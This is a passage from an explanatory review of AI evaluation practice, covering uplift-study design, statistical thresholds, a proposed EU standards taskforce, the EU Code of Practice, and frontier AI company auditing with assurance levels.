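People can also get better at using AI, so an uplift study can underestimate a model's future effect even if the model stays the same. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from generative AI at first, but thought the novice might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

Suppose a model raises the success rate by 5 points for inexperienced users and by 25 points for experienced ones. If 80% of users are inexperienced, the average uplift is 9 points. If that share later falls to 20%, the average rises to 21 points. A developer that chose its safeguards based on the first figure would later have too few.

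Another interviewee complained that researchers often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. A representative sample of today's users suits a study of present use, while researchers studying future use can recruit experienced users or train the participants. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed wanted participants in tests of maximum capability to have training or experience. Without training, a novice in a laboratory may not realise that a chatbot can examine a photograph of a failed experiment.

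Training can bias a study if only the AI group receives it, because the lessons may also teach participants something about biology. Giving both groups the same training avoids this. Researchers can also measure AI skill beforehand and randomise separately within each skill level, which lets them report the effect at each level. But Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect, and few of the studies discussed in the interviews were that large.

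Participants' expectations can also affect the results. People know when they are using a chatbot, so researchers can't disguise the treatment with a placebo, as they would in a drug trial. Someone who believes that AI is powerful may try harder or give up less easily. That distorts an estimate of the model's own contribution, but it may be part of the effect a policymaker wants to measure. Researchers can at least hide from graders which group produced each answer.

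### Tasks, participants and secrecy

The remaining challenges are more familiar from other fields, but they can still undermine a safety conclusion. Real attackers can choose among many methods, while a study can usually test only a few. AI that doesn't help with one route to a weapon may still help with another. Interviewees suggested sharing libraries of tasks, so that organisations could cover more routes without each paying for all of them.

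Researchers also can't recruit real terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. Even for a study of legal work, one interviewee used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another interviewee proposed studying ordinary work through the gradual release of new products. If a company gives some offices access before others for reasons unrelated to their staff's ability, researchers can compare the offices. This method would be of little use for studying bioweapons.

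Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. An interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a complex project. Paskov and colleagues favour tiered access, in which the public receives a limited account and trusted reviewers receive more detail.

Because every study involves compromises, they recommend that policymakers rely on several studies with different designs. The differences matter because if every control group has easy access to chatbots, all the studies will tend to underestimate uplift, and averaging their results won't remove the error.

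### Limits of the interview study

The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often they occur or how much they distort results. Sixteen people is a reasonable number for a small field, and the later interviews raised few new themes. But interviewees recommended other interviewees, so the study may have missed people outside their professional circles. Fourteen of the 16 worked for US institutions.

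Only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. This is probably the most serious gap, because companies use uplift studies in their release decisions and may have solutions or problems that outsiders don't know about. The proposed fixes are also mostly suggestions that the team collected but didn't test.

### Principles for randomised trials

Kelly and colleagues go further and turn such advice into five principles and 33 guidelines. They first object that organisations define "uplift" in conflicting ways. By their account, RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for the help AI might give people who want to cause harm. Anthropic also focuses on dangerous weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next,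 which may not involve human users at all.

The complaint is fair, although the summary of RAND's position is slightly inaccurate. RAND's 2025 definition, as McCaslin and colleagues quote it, covers any impact on human performance, including a harmful one. Kelly and colleagues prefer the term "AI evaluation RCT" (randomised controlled trial) and propose a standard sentence for reporting results, giving the population, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. If researchers adopted this sentence, the different definitions of uplift would cause much less confusion.

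The five principles include statistical conclusion validity, which was not in the interview study. For new claims about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Even without any cheating, the 20-point gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.03, which is above the stricter threshold. To have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold, the study would need about 153 people per group, compared with 90 for the usual one.

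A strict significance threshold makes sense for a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive, because a false positive could mislead many buyers. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, where a false negative may be worse. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report effect sizes and confidence intervals and to treat p-values as degrees of evidence, so that a safety team could act on a worrying result that falls short of the threshold.

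Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the 33 guidelines produce better evidence. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some teams will find the full set demanding, but they are wary of a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another. They would rather make the guidelines easier to follow, with ready-made registration forms, sample-size calculators and training.

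## Who should set the standards and check the results

Guidelines for sound evaluation have little effect if developers can ignore them. In their 2024 taskforce paper, Paskov, Lukas Berglund, Everett Smith and Lisa Soder therefore proposed a permanent EU body to write standards for general-purpose AI evaluations, keep them up to date and check that evaluators meet them. Paskov's later work covers auditing AI companies as well as testing their models.

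### The proposed taskforce

Paskov and colleagues warned that fixed standards could do harm. If the EU wrote a particular chemistry quiz into law, within a few years the questions might be in models' training data, and models might be able to operate laboratory software, which the quiz doesn't test. Developers would still have to run the quiz, but a reassuring score would mean little. Paskov and her colleagues therefore wanted a body of independent researchers that could revise the standards as models and risks changed.

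The AI Act already provided for two bodies that could house the taskforce. One was the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whose legal tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating GPAI models. The other was the Advisory Forum, which includes industry, academia and civil society and can set up sub-groups. Company experts could be members of a taskforce in the Forum, but a taskforce in the Panel could only consult them. The Forum also has a permanent seat for CEN, a European standards organisation that cooperates formally with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That could help EU standards become international ones.

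The taskforce would have three duties:

1. **Matching tests to risks.** It would help the Panel maintain a list of systemic risks and describe experiments that could show whether each risk is present.
2. **Updating standards.** It would publish revised standards about once a year, or sooner after an alert, and identify cases in which standards don't improve safety.
3. **Checking quality.** It would approve outside evaluators, review their fitness about once a year, and audit evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office.

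Checking quality is the taskforce's most ambitious duty and the hardest to reconcile with its position. The taskforce would be part of a body that advises the AI Office, but it would also audit the AI Office's work. It would write the standards, license the people who apply them and inspect the results, so nobody outside it would be responsible for catching a bad standard.

### Documents and access

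For this work, Paskov and colleagues asked that developers give the taskforce descriptions of the training data, computing power and model architecture, along with benchmark scores, the model's responses, the elicitation methods, and the number of employee-hours each evaluation took. The hours are useful to know because a low score on a dangerous task is more reassuring after two months of elicitation than after two days.

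Developers would also give evaluators access to the version of the model customers use, a version without safeguards, the model's internal workings, and separate components such as content filters, and would let them fine-tune the model. Access to separate components lets an evaluator tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking its answers. Such access could expose trade secrets, so the paper suggested that developers use restricted software interfaces, secure rooms on their own premises and enforceable confidentiality agreements. It also proposed that the amount of access be proportional to the risk being assessed.

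### How EU standards might spread

Paskov and colleagues expected EU standards to influence other countries in two ways, both known as the "Brussels effect". Foreign governments might copy the standards, perhaps through ISO or the AI institutes. Companies might also adopt them worldwide to sell in the EU, which accounted for 15% to 22% of the AI market according to earlier estimates.

Christoph (2026) builds on the proposal in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* and argues that cost will decide the matter. If a separate evaluation report costs €1 million per jurisdiction and a report in a common format costs €2 million, the common report is cheaper once three jurisdictions accept it. Christoph recommends standardising what a report must contain but not how evaluators run their tests, so that a regulator in Tokyo could check the model version, access, elicitation and statistics without repeating the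 tests. This would preserve some variety in methods, but a regulator might still reject a clearly reported test as too weak.

### Objections and alternatives

Besides the usual dangers of poor funding and industry influence, Paskov and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed taskforce might fail to recruit enough talented people, because government pay is low, hiring is slow and conflict-of-interest rules exclude many experts. It might also work too slowly to keep up with AI. To address these problems, they recommended competitive salaries, flexible hiring, and the authority to design new procedures instead of inheriting those of government or industry.

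They offered no specific remedy for the other two risks. Standards create extra work, which could discourage new evaluators from entering a field that already has too few and leave existing ones less time to experiment. Standards could also give governments and the public a false sense of security and draw money and attention away from better ways to manage risk. This second risk is especially worrying because, as they admitted, it would be difficult to tell whether the standards were working.

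The paper listed five other approaches that could supplement or replace the taskforce. Governments could regulate the effects of AI systems instead of the test methods, require companies to share more information, or pay for shared testing infrastructure. A wider community could develop standards through open competitions, and bounty programmes could reward people who find dangerous flaws. Most of these would work alongside a taskforce. Regulating effects is the main alternative to one, because it would leave companies free to choose their test methods. However, it offers little protection against a catastrophe, since regulators could act only after it happened.

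### Four assumptions behind the proposal

The case for a taskforce rests on four assumptions, some better supported than others. The first is that good standards can improve risk assessment and governance. The reviews by Bean and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues found many weak tests and missing settings, so there is room for improvement, but neither tested whether official standards would lead to it.

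Paskov and colleagues also assume that standards have more legitimacy and impact when they come from institutions that can enforce them. This is plausible, particularly for impact, because a company has more reason to follow a standard that can affect its right to sell a model. The effect on legitimacy is less certain, since companies may see the same standard as political.

The two remaining assumptions have the least evidence: that a dedicated taskforce would produce better standards than separate discussions among companies, evaluators and governments, and that its benefits would exceed its costs. The paper does not compare a taskforce with a looser arrangement or estimate the costs. It acknowledges that evidence in the field is sparse and suggests interviews, surveys, forecasts and impact evaluations to improve it.

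### What the EU set up

RAND's list of Lisa Soder's publications includes a 2025 version of the proposal titled *Toward Best Practices for AI Evaluation and Governance*. The EU doesn't appear to have created the taskforce. As of November 2026, the European Commission described the Scientific Panel's work without mentioning a sub-group for evaluation standards.

The Signatory Taskforce has a similar name but a different purpose. According to the European Commission, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice set it up to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests done before release. Using such information could improve external validity, but a forum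 for regulated companies doesn't replace independent researchers who check their evaluations.

The European Commission appointed both possible host bodies on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 members, including Brundage, and advises on evaluation methods, systemic risks and the classification of models. In October it held a special meeting on topics including incidents in which people lost control of models.

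The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel's powers. Members can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures. A third of the members can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse. Individual experts may carry out evaluations for the Commission. But the panel's legal tasks don't include licensing outside evaluators or auditing the evaluations that companies commission.

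Its creation also gives some support to the objection about slow procedures. The call for applicants opened in June 2025, so recruitment alone took almost a year. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had already worried about the AI Office's capacity. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended higher pay and headhunting, much as Paskov and colleagues had.

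### The criteria in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the closest thing the EU has to the proposed standards. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. Signatories must ensure that their full evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

These are three of the four criteria in the 2024 paper, with similar definitions. The Code's list of ways to show internal validity also overlaps with the paper: large enough samples, measures of statistical power, precautions against leaked test questions, and repeated runs. This doesn't show that the paper influenced the Code, because these ideas are established in other sciences, and Paskov and colleagues took their definition of reproducibility from earlier work.

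The Code doesn't list portability as a separate criterion, although it mentions public tools and technical standards as ways to show reproducibility. It doesn't name construct validity either, so an evaluator could document a large, repeatable test in detail without thinking enough about whether it measures the right thing. The Code partly addresses this by requiring evaluation teams to include people who know the risk being evaluated.

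The Code would give evaluation teams much of the access that the 2024 paper proposed for a standards body. Under the Code, these teams should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Four weeks may be enough to run an existing benchmark carefully, but it is probably too short for a new uplift study with more than a hundred participants.

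While the Code was being drafted, interface, the think tank where Soder works, called mandatory outside assessment before release probably the most contentious measure and defended it against growing industry opposition. The final Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met certain conditions. It can also proceed without them if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens a company's incentive to help more of them become qualified.

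Much of the Code relies on flexible terms such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art". These terms keep the rules from becoming outdated quickly, but somebody has to decide what they mean for a given model. That need is the best remaining argument for a body like the taskforce. Some rules on who checks the results have since become law, at least for the Commission's own tests. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

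### The international guidance

Governments have also been working together on methods through what was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. UK AISI says the network has refocused on the science of evaluation.

NAAIMES's July 2026 best-practice document is useful but covers only part of the problem. Many of its recommendations also apply to AI agents, but it leaves out red-teaming and assessments of expert-level ability. Decisions about the most dangerous abilities often depend on these kinds of test, so an evaluator deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would need further guidance.

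The document is also only weak evidence for the Brussels effect. The EU belongs to the network, but so do governments with their own approaches, and agreement among them isn't evidence that they adopted the EU's.

### From evaluating models to auditing companies

Even a perfect evaluation of a model leaves out much of what determines whether a company is safe. Suppose an outside team finds that a model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. If the company stores the model on a poorly protected server, a thief could copy it and remove the safeguards. The company might also have a more capable version that the team never tested and use it internally.

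In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that outside auditors examine an AI company as a whole. The auditors would verify its claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would need non-public information, potentially including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

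Paskov and Soder are among the paper's 48 authors. According to a note in the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, except for Brundage, the corresponding author. The paper is therefore better evidence of the direction of Paskov's work than of her position on each recommendation. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models or products, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became standard. This makes independent scrutiny of the expected benefits more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

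The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
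- **AAL-3** would involve still fewer assumptions and a fuller examination, but it isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to affect their conclusions. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels could reduce false reassurance, since a company could no longer describe both a brief review and a deep investigation simply as "audits". But readers could easily mistake a level for a safety rating, when it only describes how deep the investigation was. A company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and receive a terrible report. Even with access to every internal document, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a model is safe if the tests can't detect the danger.

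Audits can also become outdated, as uplift studies do when a developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing software automatically.

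### Overseeing the auditors

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

For stronger protection, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. The government would have final approval over the new body's standards, and the body could revoke the accreditation of poor auditors. The 2024 paper also cited the PCAOB as a model, but it had the taskforce audit evaluations directly. Under the newer plan, private auditors would do that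 work and the oversight body would supervise them. This should make it easier to increase the number of audits, although it adds another institution that companies could try to influence.

AVERI is still working out the details. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists sample projects for research fellows, including standards for access and conflicts of interest, a regular report on the state of AI auditing, and an AI version of the PCAOB. Another possibility is an AI version of FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The PCAOB oversees auditors, whereas a body like FINRA would oversee the AI companies themselves.

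The US federal government has expanded its own testing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). These agreements cover testing and research on AI systems, which is much narrower than an audit of a company's security and decision-making.
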